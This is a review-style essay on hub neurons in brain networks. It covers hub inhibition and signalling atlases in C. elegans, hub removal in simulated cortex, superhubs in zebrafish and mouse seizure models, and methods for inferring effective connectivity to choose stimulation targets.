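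Uzel, Kato and Zimmer (2022), in *A set of hub neurons and non-local connectivity features support global brain dynamics*, compared the wiring with correlations in neuron activity across the brain. Two neurons were more likely to be active together if they received input from similar sets of neurons, or belonged to certain three-neuron wiring patterns. Including connection strength did not improve predictions of which neurons would be active together. The hubs were responsible for much of this structure, so the team inhibited several at once. The brain-wide correlations then broke down. *Connectomics in worms*, a summary on Kerem Uzel's website, equates these hubs with the rich club.

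This intervention on structural hubs supports the idea that they coordinate the worm's brain, but it doesn't identify a switch, for two reasons. First, the team inhibited several hubs together, so the result applies to the group, as with the kick neurons of Torre and colleagues. Second, most of the correlation between two neurons may come from transitions in which both change their activity at once. That correlation would disappear if the transitions stopped, but also if each neuron kept switching at its own time. Only if the transitions stopped would the hubs be necessary for changes of state, and telling the two cases apart would require counting the transitions.

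Inhibiting hubs also removes a lot of activity. Chang, Mazuera and colleagues (2026), in *The volatile anesthetic isoflurane causes global suppression of neuronal activity*, recorded from 15 worms while awake and under two doses of isoflurane. The drug suppressed neurons in proportion to how active they had been before, so the well-connected AVA and AVE, which are very active in awake worms, lost a great deal of activity. Chang and colleagues suggest that anaesthesia disrupts coordination through this large loss of activity at the hubs. But the drug acts on every neuron, so the experiment can't separate the effect of suppressing the hubs from the effect of suppressing the other neurons. A stringent control for targeted inhibition of hubs would be to inhibit equally active neurons with few connections.

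### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A wiring diagram shows only where signals could travel. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured where signals actually travel. They made the worm's neurons sensitive to light, then every 30 seconds aimed a 0.3- or 0.5-second pulse of light at one neuron in the head of an immobilised worm, while recording calcium, which rises when neurons are active, in the rest of the head. They combined data from 113 worms.

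The resulting atlas covers 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to stimulation of the first to count as functionally connected. For example, stimulating AVER activated AVAR, as expected from the many synapses that AVE cells make onto AVA cells. Functional connections also include indirect ones, in which the signal travels through other neurons.

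Overall, the wiring predicted the responses poorly. Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's network using its known connections and common assumptions about how neurons behave. Pairs of neurons with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones, but the simulation predicted the size of individual responses less accurately than guessing the average would have. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and some neurons responded strongly although the simulation predicted almost nothing. Fitting the strengths and signs of the known connections to the data helped, but the agreement remained poor.

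Part of the mismatch between the wiring and the responses arises because neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. A mutation in the gene *unc-31* blocks one major form of this release. In 18 mutant worms, a smaller share of neuron pairs was functionally connected, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring, but the agreement was still poor.

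### Two mostly different sets of hubs

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) treated the functional connections as a separate network and looked for its hubs. This signalling network has 1,151 links between 188 head neurons, while the wiring diagram has 3,250 links between the same neurons. The average neuron therefore has about 12 links in the signalling network and 35 in the wiring diagram, counting both incoming and outgoing links.

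The signalling network has a rich club of 16 neurons with at least 25 links each, five of which have at least 40. Only two of the 16, AVEL and AVER, also belong to the rich club of the wiring:

| | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hubs of the wiring only | AVA, AVB, RIM |
| Hubs of both networks | AVEL, AVER |
| Hubs of the signalling network only | AVJ, M3L, M3R, OLLR, OLQDR, RMDDL, RMDDR |

The signalling hubs include sensory neurons (OLLR and OLQDR), motor neurons (RMDDL and RMDDR), and two neurons, M3L and M3R, in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has almost no synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Their overlap with the wiring hubs, a single left-right pair, is hardly more than chance, because sixteen neurons picked at random from 188 would include about one of any dozen wiring hubs. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's number of links in the signalling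 network and its number in the wiring network was only 0.22.

Dvali and colleagues offer several explanations. Some synapses may have no effect under the experimental conditions. A neuron with many outgoing connections may spread its signal so thinly that none of its targets responds much. Signals may reach distant neurons through several steps. Some neurons also influence others without synapses, which would explain how M3L can be a hub despite being isolated in the wiring diagram.

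The method probably also misses some of the wiring hubs' influence. A calcium recording shows inhibition only if the target neuron was already active, so the atlas undercounts inhibitory effects. If a command neuron works partly by keeping the neurons for the opposite direction quiet, many of its effects would be missing. The count of links also includes both the neurons a hub influences and those it responds to, but only influencing many others would make a neuron a candidate for controlling the network. In the signalling network, the pharyngeal neurons mostly send signals, while many of the worm's main smell and taste neurons, surprisingly, receive more than they send.

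The most serious problem is uneven sampling. Randi and colleagues measured some pairs 59 times and others only once, and a weak response is much easier to detect in 59 trials. Suppose two neurons each influence 40 others, but the experiment detects 60% of the first neuron's effects and 15% of the second's. The network would then show 24 outgoing links for the first and 6 for the second. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026), which reuses the atlas, reports that only 168 of the 188 neurons have stimulation data, so the other 20 can't have any outgoing links. Dvali and colleagues treat unmeasured pairs as unconnected, since the density they report is the number of links divided by all possible pairs.

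The number of times a neuron was observed correlates with its number of signalling links at 0.71, so it accounts for about half of the variation in links, whereas the number of anatomical connections accounts for about 5%. Dvali and colleagues point out that the hubs have far more links than their sampling alone would predict, and that some frequently observed neurons are not hubs, so the signalling hubs are unlikely to be purely an artefact. But uneven sampling weakens any correlation with the wiring, so the true correlation is probably stronger than 0.22. With more even data, neurons near the cut-off of 25 links could also move in or out of the club.

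The atlas also doesn't contradict the hub inhibition results of Uzel and colleagues. A neuron that can't activate many others by itself may still be necessary for coordinating them, just as an input to an AND gate can't turn the gate on alone but is still required.

### Simulated stimulation in recent models

To estimate what the wiring alone would produce, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, stimulated the neurons of a 279-neuron model one at a time. Of the 123 neurons in five well-studied circuits, 34 made other neurons oscillate when stimulated, and 19 of those 34 were sensory neurons. Stimulating the circuits for smell and touch synchronised the network more than stimulating the circuits for crawling did. But the smell and touch circuits in the study also include the hub neurons AVA, AVB, AVD, AVE and PVC, so this difference doesn't show how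 hubs compare with other cells. Gap junctions strongly influenced which neurons responded together, so identifying hubs from chemical synapses alone could be misleading.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core set of neurons that control the direction of crawling. Without any stimulus, the network settled at a fixed point where the neurons for forward crawling were more active than those for reversing. If that is its only resting state, input from outside the core would have to both trigger a reversal and sustain it.

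Three classes of neurons would allow a test of the competing predictions in living worms. AVA is a hub of the wiring and essential according to the control model, but not a hub of the signalling network. AVJ is a hub only of the signalling network. AVE is a hub of both but is not among the 12 essential classes. An experimenter could briefly silence each class, alone and in combination with the others, and count how often the worm switches between forward and backward crawling. Equally active neurons with few links would serve as controls.

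## Removing the best-connected cells from simulated cortex and zebrafish seizure networks

Researchers can kill a named neuron in a worm, but they can't yet remove a few thousand chosen cells from the cortex of a living mammal, though they can do so in a simulation. In *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics*, Eyal Gal, Oren Amsalem and colleagues (2021) removed the best-connected neurons from a detailed model of rodent cortex, and its synchronized bursts stopped. Hadjiabadi, Lovett-Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Maximally selective single-cell target for circuit control in epilepsy models*, fitted networks to recordings from zebrafish that were about to have a seizure. In those networks, the number of connections a cell had was a poor guide to whether it mattered, and the pattern of connections around it was a better one. Both teams recorded or reconstructed real neurons,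 but removed cells and connections only in simulations.

### Thousands of cells at a time

The cortical model covers 0.3 cubic millimetres and contains 31,346 neurons of 55 types in six layers. About 7.8 million connections, made up of 36.4 million synapses, link the neurons. An algorithm predicted these connections from the shapes of reconstructed neurons, within limits set by experiments, so they were not traced in a real piece of cortex.

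Gal and colleagues ranked the neurons by degree, the total number of incoming and outgoing connections, and removed the highest-ranked first. Most of the hubs are pyramidal cells in layers 4 to 6. Removing them never broke the network into separate pieces, and removing 5,000 increased the average shortest path between two neurons only from 2.48 to 2.69 connections.

The effect on activity was much larger. The model's behaviour depends on the calcium concentration around the cells, which affects how readily synapses release their transmitter. At 1.4 millimolar (mM), the whole network bursts about once per second, and at 1.25 mM the neurons fire out of step with one another. The team removed cells from the bursting network:

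| Neurons removed | Share of the network | Hubs removed | Random cells removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,977 | 9.5% | far fewer bursts | no change in bursts |
| 7,993 | 25.5% | no bursts | no change in bursts |

In the intact network, neurons fired 3.7 times per second on average. Removing hubs also reduced the firing rate and a measure of synchrony more than removing random cells did. Each ten-second simulation ran twice, so the intact network produced only about 20 bursts. That is enough to show that the bursts disappeared, but not to measure small changes in their rate.

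The experiment shows that the hubs matter as a group, but not that any single one is decisive. The effect took thousands of deletions, and the team doesn't report deleting cells one at a time. In the young hippocampus, by contrast, stimulating one cell can stop the bursts.

### Why the network left its synchronous state

More than 97% of the removed hubs were excitatory, compared with 85% of all neurons. Removing 7,993 hubs therefore removes about 29% of the excitatory cells but at most 5% of the inhibitory ones, which should make bursts less likely whether or not the lost cells are hubs. To test whether this imbalance explained the effect, Gal and colleagues also removed random cells with the same ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells as the hubs. This did more harm than removing cells entirely at random, but less than removing hubs. The number of connections lost was not the main factor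 either.

Some invented numbers show how hubs can matter more than the number of connections they take with them. Suppose each spike in the intact network triggers 1.2 further spikes on average, so a little activity grows into a burst. A tenth of the cells are hubs that receive a fifth of all connections and send an average number. Removing a cell that receives a connection wastes the spike that would have travelled along it:

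| Cells removed | Connections lost | Further spikes per spike |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.20 |
| A random 10% | 19% | 1.08 |
| A random 15% | 28% | 1.02 |
| The 10% that are hubs | 28% | 0.96 |

Only the last removal brings the figure below 1, where activity dies out instead of growing. Removing a random 15% of cells cuts just as many connections, but the surviving cells keep more of their targets. The real model also has inhibition and synapses that change with use, so this is only a sketch of the likely cause. It fits the role of calcium in the model, where lowering calcium also weakens the spread of excitation and takes the network out of its bursting state.

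If this is right, hubs matter because of the excitation that passes through them, and a network with the same total excitation but no hubs should still burst. Nolte, Gal and colleagues (2020) had already built such a network in *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*. They rewired the excitatory connections of the same model according to the average shape of each cell type instead of the shapes of individual cells. The new network had only 0.12% fewer excitatory connections, but it lost its hubs, defined as the top 0.5% of cells by incoming or outgoing connections. It became synchronous at a lower calcium concentration than the original, so it was slightly more prone to bursts.

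Networks can therefore synchronise without hubs, although a network that has them can depend on them. The two interventions test different things because deleting hubs removes their excitation, whereas rewiring moves it to other cells. The rewiring also changed other features, such as how densely a cell's neighbours connect to one another, so it doesn't isolate what hubs contribute.

A further difficulty is that Nolte and colleagues call the bursting state "nonbiological". They consider the model most lifelike at 1.25 mM calcium, just below the transition. There, removing hubs from the undisturbed network still had a greater effect than removing random cells, but the difference was smaller.

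A test with simulated sensory input partly answers this objection. Gal and colleagues kept calcium at 1.25 mM and drove the network through 574 fibres from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. The input rose and fell once per second, as if a pattern of bars were drifting past the eye. The intact network responded with bursts that were more synchronized than the input. Removing 2,500 random cells, or 8% of the network, reduced this extra synchrony only slightly, but removing 2,500 hubs made the response less synchronized than the input. So the hubs also matter for responses to a stimulus in the more lifelike regime.

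### Layer 5

The team then removed hubs from one layer at a time. Removing those in layer 5 generally did the most harm, though less than removing hubs from all layers together. Removing those in layer 6 did nearly as much harm on most measures but had little effect on the number of bursts. Removing hubs from layers 2 and 3 slightly raised the firing rate, perhaps because those layers contain relatively many inhibitory cells.

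Gal and colleagues attribute the importance of layer 5 to its excitatory cells, which have more connections per cell than any other population in the model. This is plausible, but the random removals drew cells from the whole network, and the team doesn't report removing random excitatory cells from layer 5 alone. Without that control, the damage could come from losing the layer's best-connected cells or from losing layer 5 cells of any kind. The two explanations are harder to separate in large removals anyway, because deleting 15,000 hubs almost eliminated the largest cell types in layer 5.

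Researchers can already target layer 5 excitatory cells genetically, and the team suggests silencing them in living animals while recording from the cortex. That experiment would test whether the cell type matters, but not whether the hubs within it do.

### From a zebrafish brain to a table of weights

A larval zebrafish is small and transparent enough for a microscope to record from most of its brain at once. Hadjiabadi and colleagues imaged three larvae about twice per second for 25 minutes each, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. After five minutes they added pentylenetetrazol, a drug that blocks inhibition and causes seizures. They extracted the activity of 5,000 to 7,000 neurons per fish.

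All three fish had at least one seizure. The average correlation between neurons rose from 0.28 before the drug to 0.375 in the period leading up to a seizure and 0.55 during it. The team modelled only the first two periods, so their networks describe a brain approaching a seizure but not the seizure itself.

They wanted the effective connectivity, an estimate of which neurons influence which, inferred here from activity alone. To get it, they built a recurrent network with one unit per recorded neuron and adjusted its weights until each unit reproduced the activity of its neuron. The preprint, *Maximally selective single cell target for circuit control in epilepsy* (2020), gives the equation:

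$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + g\sum_j J_{ij}\tanh(x_j) + h_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input current of neuron $i$, $J_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $h_i$ is a little noise. The constant $g$ is 1.25, large enough for the network to generate activity by itself. The sum of the weighted inputs, without $g$, is the model's estimate of the neuron's recorded signal. At every time step, the fitting rule changes the weights to reduce the difference between this estimate and the recording. For example, if the estimate is 0.5 and the recorded value is 0.8, the rule mostly strengthens the weights from neurons active at that moment.

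The team allowed only 10% of the possible connections and scaled each change to a connection's weight by how strongly the two brain regions connect in an anatomical map. They fitted the baseline period first, then used the result as the starting point for fitting the period after the drug. With 6,000 neurons, the model still has 3.6 million weights, about as many as the values recorded in five minutes, so a different set of weights might fit equally well.

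### What makes a hub a superhub

To find hubs, Hadjiabadi and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of the excitatory weights, counted each neuron's connections, and called the top 10% by outgoing connections "outgoing hubs". The drug barely changed how many connections these hubs had. But forcing a single hub to fire for half a second disturbed the modelled network much more after the drug than before it.

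The team looked for the cause in a pattern of three cells called a feedforward motif, in which A excites B and C, and B also excites C. A's signal therefore reaches C twice, directly and through B. Suppose hubs P and Q each excite four cells. P's four targets don't connect to one another, so P starts no feedforward motifs. Q's four targets form a chain in which each excites the next, so Q starts three, even though both hubs have the same connection count.

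One new connection can also create several patterns. Suppose three hubs each excite the same two cells, X and Y, and hub 1 also excites hub 2. This gives two patterns, one ending at X and one at Y. If hub 2 then excites hub 3, there are four. Similarly, the fitted networks had more connections between outgoing hubs after the drug. They contained more than 25,000 feedforward patterns but fewer than ten closed loops of three cells.

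The score that defines a superhub is less direct than a count of these patterns. For each outgoing hub, an algorithm finds a surrounding cluster $X$ of cells that share many feedforward patterns. The score, called motif conductance, is then

$$\phi(X) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(X)}{\mathrm{vol}(X)}$$

where $\mathrm{cut}(X)$ is the number of patterns with cells both inside and outside the cluster, and $\mathrm{vol}(X)$ counts every place that a cell of the cluster occupies in a pattern. (If the rest of the network occupies fewer places than the cluster, the formula uses that number.) Take a cluster with two patterns entirely inside it and a third that has two of its three cells inside. The cluster's cells fill 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 places and one pattern crosses the boundary, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. Adding a pattern with just one cell inside raises it to 2/9, or 0.22. In the fitted networks, the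 score rose from 0.145 before the drug to 0.218 after it.

Hadjiabadi and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that excitation can easily spread from the cluster to the rest of the network. They describe superhubs as unusually rich in feedforward patterns, but a superhub is more precisely an outgoing hub whose surrounding cluster shares many of its patterns with outside cells. If all of Q's patterns stayed inside its cluster, Q would score zero no matter how many it had.

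The team called a hub a superhub if it was in the top 27.5% by this score, which gave 41 cells. The score did not correlate with the number of outgoing connections. The team set the cut-off at the point where disconnecting more hubs no longer changed the activity much, so the definition depends on the effect it is meant to predict. Cut-offs of 30% and 35% gave the same main results, which makes this circularity less worrying.

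### Disconnecting superhubs

To test stability, the team forced one outgoing hub at a time to fire and measured how much this changed the variance of the network's average activity. They repeated this for 310 hubs, with different sets of cells disconnected:

| Modelled network | Change in variance after forcing one hub to fire |
|---|---|
| Before the drug, intact | 39.8% |
| After the drug, intact | 69.1% |
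| After the drug, superhubs disconnected | 19.2% |
| After the drug, as many randomly chosen ordinary hubs disconnected | 57.1% |
| After the drug, as many of the lowest-scoring hubs disconnected | 77.4% |

Disconnecting superhubs made the network far more stable, while disconnecting ordinary hubs either stabilized it slightly or made it less stable. In a separate test, disconnecting the hubs with the most outgoing connections did not significantly alter the network's activity. Disconnecting high-scoring hubs changed the activity more than disconnecting low-scoring ones, even though it removed fewer connections, so the superhubs' greater effect doesn't come from losing more connections. The connections removed made up less than 0.1% of those in the network.

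Some of the drop occurs because the 310 hubs tested include the superhubs themselves, and forcing a disconnected cell to fire has less effect. Superhubs are only 13% of those hubs, so this is unlikely to explain most of the drop. A more serious problem is that the "random" cells in the table are random *hubs*. The team doesn't report disconnecting cells chosen at random from the whole network, so the results show that superhubs matter more than other hubs, but not how either compares with a typical neuron. The very small P values were also calculated as if the 310 cells were independent, although they come from three fish.

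These results are compatible with those from the simulated cortex. Gal and colleagues deleted thousands of whole cells, chosen by their total number of connections, whereas Hadjiabadi and colleagues cut a tiny fraction of the connections and counted only strong excitatory outputs. Connection counts could identify a population that a network needs but fail to identify the few dozen cells with the most influence.

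It is also unclear whether so much stability is desirable. Without superhubs, the network responded only half as strongly as it had before the drug. A brain that barely reacts to a disturbance might be safe from seizures but process information badly, and the team didn't model any normal function that disconnecting superhubs could impair. In the commentary *Neuronal Superhubs*, Kadam (2022) argues that superhubs are probably important in healthy brains too, which would make such impairment a real risk.

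### From epileptic mice to a test in living animals

The team repeated the analysis in three healthy and three chronically epileptic mice, fitting networks to 600 to 800 neurons from each mouse's dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The conductance score averaged 0.21 in healthy mice and 0.31 in epileptic ones. Disconnecting superhubs again stabilized the modelled networks more than disconnecting other hubs did.

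The mouse data also suggested that many superhubs may be adult-born granule cells. Most neurons form before or soon after birth, but the dentate gyrus keeps adding these cells in adulthood. They made up less than 18% of the recorded cells but 75% of the superhubs. That percentage is uncertain because the analysis included only eight superhubs, but the finding offers a way to target likely superhubs genetically without fitting a model first.

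Targeting individual superhubs would be harder. When the team fitted models to successive parts of an hour-long recording, 54% of the superhubs in one part were still superhubs 15 minutes later. This is far above chance, since about 2% of all cells were superhubs. But the analysis takes up to 20 minutes, and by then nearly half of the targets might no longer be superhubs.

Hadjiabadi and colleagues say that their predictions still need testing in living animals, and no experiment on individually identified superhubs appears to have followed. The closest test is Chen, Xu and colleagues' (2023) *Adult-born neurons in critical period maintain hippocampal seizures via local aberrant excitatory circuits*. They repeatedly stimulated the hippocampus of mice with electricity until it reliably caused seizures, then made granule cells born about three days later sensitive to light. Four and eight weeks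 after that, they triggered new seizures and immediately silenced these cells for 30 seconds. This shortened the seizures, while activating the cells instead lengthened them.

This supports the idea that adult-born cells influence seizures, but it doesn't confirm the prediction about superhubs. Chen and colleagues manipulated the cells as a population, and most of them may not have been superhubs. Silencing them also didn't delay the generalized seizure or make it less severe, so the cells seem to help maintain seizures, whereas the superhub models describe the period before a seizure begins. In recordings, these cells became less active during a seizure, while older granule cells became more active.

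*Increasing adult-born neurons protects mice from epilepsy* (2024) reports the opposite effect, and notes that young adult-born cells can inhibit other granule cells. The cells' time of birth may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues traced the harmful effect to cells born in a short period after the repeated stimulation, which then formed abnormal excitatory connections with older granule cells. A treatment that silenced all adult-born cells could therefore suppress some that protect against seizures along with those that prolong them.

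## Choosing target neurons from recordings when the wiring is unknown

Hadjiabadi and colleagues had no wiring diagram of the zebrafish brain, so they used recorded activity to infer which neurons were superhubs. Researchers who work with mammals usually have no wiring diagram either. Having one might not be enough anyway, since even the worm's nearly complete diagram poorly predicted how its neurons responded to stimulation.

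The usual alternative is to stimulate one site after another until one has an effect. *Towards model-based design of causal manipulations of brain circuits* (De, Kiani and Mazzucato, 2025) points out that this is slow and can degrade the electrodes. Trying patterns of stimulation one by one is infeasible. If an experimenter can stimulate any combination of 20 neurons at each of five time steps, there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

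A short recording could narrow the search if it showed which neurons influence the others. Some methods look for this influence between pairs of neurons. Others fit a model of the whole network to the recording and then experiment on the model. Researchers have compared the results of both approaches with the effects of real stimulation, and both work to some extent.

### How a hidden input creates a false hub

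Suppose that unit Z excites unit A after one step and unit B after two, and that A and B are not connected. Every change in Z appears first in A and then in B, so A seems to drive B. If Z also excites fifty other units, all later than A, then A looks like a hub with dozens of outgoing links, even though silencing A has no effect on any of those units.

Granger causality, a standard measure of directed influence, makes exactly this mistake if Z is missing from the recording. By its definition, A "causes" B if A's past improves the prediction of B beyond what B's own past allows. The usual version fits two linear equations, one without A and one with it:

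$$B_t = \sum_k a_k B_{t-k} + e_t \qquad\qquad B_t = \sum_k a'_k B_{t-k} + \sum_k c_k A_{t-k} + e'_t$$

It then compares the variances of the two prediction errors:

$$G_{A\to B} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{var}(e)}{\mathrm{var}(e')}$$

The result is zero if A's past doesn't help. In the three-unit example, let Z vary randomly from step to step with a variance of 1, and let A and B each copy Z after their delays, with added noise of variance 0.25:

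| Units recorded | Error variance without A | Error variance with A | $G_{A\to B}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.25 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| A, B and Z | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Including Z in both equations removes the false link. But in a real brain, an electrode array records only a tiny fraction of the neurons, and most shared inputs come from unrecorded cells.

Granger causality can also miss real connections because it assumes a linear relationship. If A's activity is −1, 0 or +1 relative to its mean, with equal probability, and B responds to the square of this value, a linear equation would not detect the connection. Transfer entropy makes the same comparison without assuming linearity, so it can detect this connection, but an unrecorded Z that drives both A and B can produce a false connection with either method.

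Turning either measure into a list of hubs also requires a threshold for what counts as a link. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026), which uses a form of transfer entropy on simulated neurons, notes that the density of the inferred network depends on this threshold. Which neurons are hubs can depend on it too. If neuron P has three links of strength 0.8 and neuron Q has ten of strength 0.4, P is the hub at a threshold of 0.5 and Q is the hub at 0.3.

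These measures all estimate effective connectivity, but *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* notes that only some of the methods imply causal influence.

### Reconstructing the cause from the effect

De and colleagues find hubs using causal flow, a measure based on a method from ecology called convergent cross-mapping. Its logic runs in the opposite direction to that of Granger causality. If A drives B, then B's history contains traces of A, so one should be able to reconstruct A from B. For example, the recent indoor temperatures of an unheated house contain information about the weather, but the weather contains no trace of the house.

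To test whether A drives B, the method describes each moment by a short stretch of B's history. For a given moment, it finds other times when B's history looked similar and uses A's values at those times to estimate A's value at the given moment. The better the estimates match A's real activity, the stronger the causal flow from A to B.

Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, tested causal flow on a simulated network in which three units drive 100 others and receive nothing back. They calculated causal flow from undisturbed activity, then stimulated single units and measured how much the others changed. The correlation with the size of these changes was 0.50 for causal flow and 0.32 for Granger causality. Transfer entropy and the other variants of Granger causality had no significant correlation.

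The team then tested two monkeys, each with a grid of 96 electrodes covering 4 by 4 millimetres of the prefrontal cortex. They recorded while the animals sat awake in the dark, then stimulated one electrode at a time for 120 milliseconds, too weakly to make the eyes move. For every other electrode, they compared spike counts in the 200 milliseconds before and after stimulation. In both monkeys, electrodes that responded significantly had received more causal flow from the stimulated electrode during the resting recording than those that did not.

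Causal flow still predicted the effects of stimulation after the team removed the dependence of both on distance from the source. Both fade with distance, which could otherwise have explained the result. None of the five alternatives (transfer entropy and four versions of Granger causality) distinguished affected from unaffected pairs in both animals.

The study mainly compares how different electrodes respond to stimulation of the same electrode. This comparison shows where the effect of stimulating a given electrode will appear, but an experimenter looking for a hub wants to know which electrode will have the largest effect overall. De and colleagues cite the study as showing that hub electrodes have larger effects than others, which is a plausible extension but a different claim. The study also measures effects as changes in spike counts, which need not amount to a change of state.

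Nejatbakhsh and colleagues tested the effect of common input by adding the same random noise to all the downstream units of their simulated network. The estimates got worse only when the noise was larger than the signal, and broke down when it was about three times as large. A hidden unit Z with regular activity would be a harder test than random noise. If Z's activity were smooth and almost fully determined the activity of two recorded units, A and B, then A's history would reveal the state of Z, and therefore the state of B. Causal flow would then link A and B although neither affects the other.

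### From a target to a plan of stimulation

Finding hubs is only the first step of the proposal by De and colleagues. They also want to calculate which currents would move a network to a chosen pattern of activity. For this they combine the network's present activity with its recent past into one long list, $z$, because a nonlinear network often behaves almost linearly when described this way. They then fit

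$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t$$

where $u_t$ lists the currents injected into the hubs. Yan and colleagues used a similar linear model for the worm, but took its matrix from the wiring. Here both matrices come from recordings made during a training period in which the experimenter injects various currents.

The method picks the sequence of currents that should reach the target with the least energy, meaning the smallest sum of squared currents. Suppose a single variable follows $z_{t+1} = 0.5z_t + u_t$ and has to go from 0 to 1. Doing this in one step takes a current of 1, with an energy of 1. Over two steps, currents of 0.4 and then 0.8 also reach the target, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 1, but their energy is only 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Slower control is gentler on the tissue, but the linear model's predictions are accurate only for a few steps, so the experimenter has to compromise on the number of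 steps.

In a simulated network, the calculated currents brought the activity close to its target even when it strayed from the predicted path. De and colleagues don't compare this with injecting currents into randomly chosen units, so their simulation shows that control through hubs is possible, but not that hubs are better targets.

The 2025 proposal had much less experimental support for its later steps than for its first:

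| Step | Evidence in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Find effective sites from spontaneous activity | monkeys, with one electrode stimulated at a time |
| Predict activity with a linear model of its history | simulated networks, worm movements and recordings of sleep rhythms, but not spiking neurons |
| Calculate a pattern of stimulation for several sites | simulated networks |

Barzon, De and colleagues (2026) have since closed part of this gap. In *Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation*, they report controlling cortical activity in real time with a system that learns from data and needs no detailed model of the circuit.

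In this work, the "target state" is a pattern of activity at one moment. The network may not stay in that state after the current stops, so reaching it is not necessarily a state transition.

### Stimulating cultures site by site

Experimenters can check predictions on a larger scale with neurons in a dish, because they can stimulate many sites and record the responses across the whole culture. Tentori, Kastellakis and colleagues did this in *Spontaneous Dynamics Predict the Effects of Targeted Intervention in Hippocampal Neuronal Cultures*, using neurons on a chip of densely packed electrodes. They stimulated one site at a time, found that the responses were consistent from trial to trial, and used them to map which sites influence which.

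They then estimated effective connectivity from ten minutes of spontaneous activity. These estimates were strongly informative about the measured map whether they used transfer entropy, cross-covariance or a version of cross-correlation that keeps the sign of the influence. The revised version of *Spontaneous Dynamics* adds that the responses formed clusters, with little spread between them, and that effective connectivity predicted both these clusters and local connections.

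Transfer entropy failed in the monkeys but succeeded here. A likely reason is that a culture receives no common inputs from other brain regions, and the chip covers much of the network. If so, we can infer little from good results in cultures about how well the measure will perform in a brain.

Predicting clusters is also easier than predicting hubs. Neighbouring neurons tend to be both correlated and connected, so even a crude measure can identify the group that will respond. But choosing a target requires ranking the sites by their influence. Tentori's (2025) thesis on cells from rat embryos, *Controllo di switches dinamici nel cervello mediante dispositivi di neuromodulazione minimamente invasivi*, addresses this ranking more directly and reports that effective connectivity can identify the best sites to stimulate.

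Another experiment suggests that the match depends on the age of the culture. *Information flow in cultured neuronal networks by transfer entropy* used transfer entropy to pick the 13 of 64 electrodes that received the strongest input, once from spontaneous activity and once from responses to stimulation. The two sets overlapped by 40.0% after 24 days in culture, 47.6% after 45 days and 58.2% after 70 days. Two random sets of 13 would overlap by about 20%, so spontaneous activity was clearly informative, but at 24 days it missed more than half of the electrodes picked from responses to stimulation. The comparison also covers only the electrodes that receive the most input, whereas a good target is one that sends the most output.

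If an experimenter keeps stimulating the same suspected hub, the connectivity estimate used to choose it may also become out of date. In *Reorganization of Burst Initiation Zones as a Signature of Stimulation-Induced Plasticity*, stimulating cortical cultures changed where their bursts began. Effective connectivity, measured by transfer entropy, changed in partly similar places, but this measure was not sensitive enough to capture the full reorganization.

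Work on cultures has also moved from mapping to control. In *HD-MEA microstimulation for causal interrogation and control*, Allegra and Tentori (2026) found that recurrent connections and short-term adaptation largely shape the responses to stimulation, and report that they can design stimulation sequences that repeatedly produce a chosen activity state. A talk announced in CIMCYC's *Hippocampal neuronal networks* (2026) describes the approach as using short training periods of random stimulation to find which patterns the culture can reach, without trying to reconstruct its circuit. Steering a network may therefore not require identifying hubs first.

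### Fitted networks and interventions they had not seen

One can also fit a recurrent network to all the recorded activity and stimulate the fitted network, instead of measuring influence pair by pair. Luo, Peng and colleagues do this in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain* to estimate connections across the whole human brain, where real stimulation is invasive or reaches too few places. The method works only if the fitted network responds to stimulation as the brain would, and a good fit to ordinary activity doesn't ensure that.

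Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, use an example with two areas, A and B, to show why recordings alone may not reveal how areas affect each other. In one possible circuit, an outside input activates A in 75% of trials, and A always activates B. In another, A and B each receive their own input, independently, in 50% of trials, and each area always activates the other. At least one input then arrives in 75% of trials. In both circuits, the two areas are therefore active together in 75% of trials and silent together in the rest, so even longer recordings would not distinguish the circuits. But if an experimenter silences B, A is still active in 75% of trials in the first circuit and in only 50% in the second.

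The team built two larger circuits with the same ambiguity, each with 500 spiking neurons in two areas, A and B. One had connections only from A to B, and the other had connections in both directions. The circuits behaved almost identically when left undisturbed, with both areas responding to a stimulus in about half of the trials. The team fitted new networks to 1,000 trials from each circuit, matching every unit to one neuron, and then activated or inactivated area B without further training.

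The generic networks had smooth units and no restrictions on their connections. The biologically constrained ones differed in four ways: their units fired spikes, each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, inhibitory units connected only within their own area, and training favoured sparse connections between areas. To find out which constraints mattered, the team also removed them one at a time. The table shows how far the activity of each fitted network was from that of the original circuit, so lower is better:

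| Fitted network | One-way circuit, undisturbed | One-way circuit, perturbed | Two-way circuit, undisturbed | Two-way circuit, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| All four constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without fixed excitatory and inhibitory units | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
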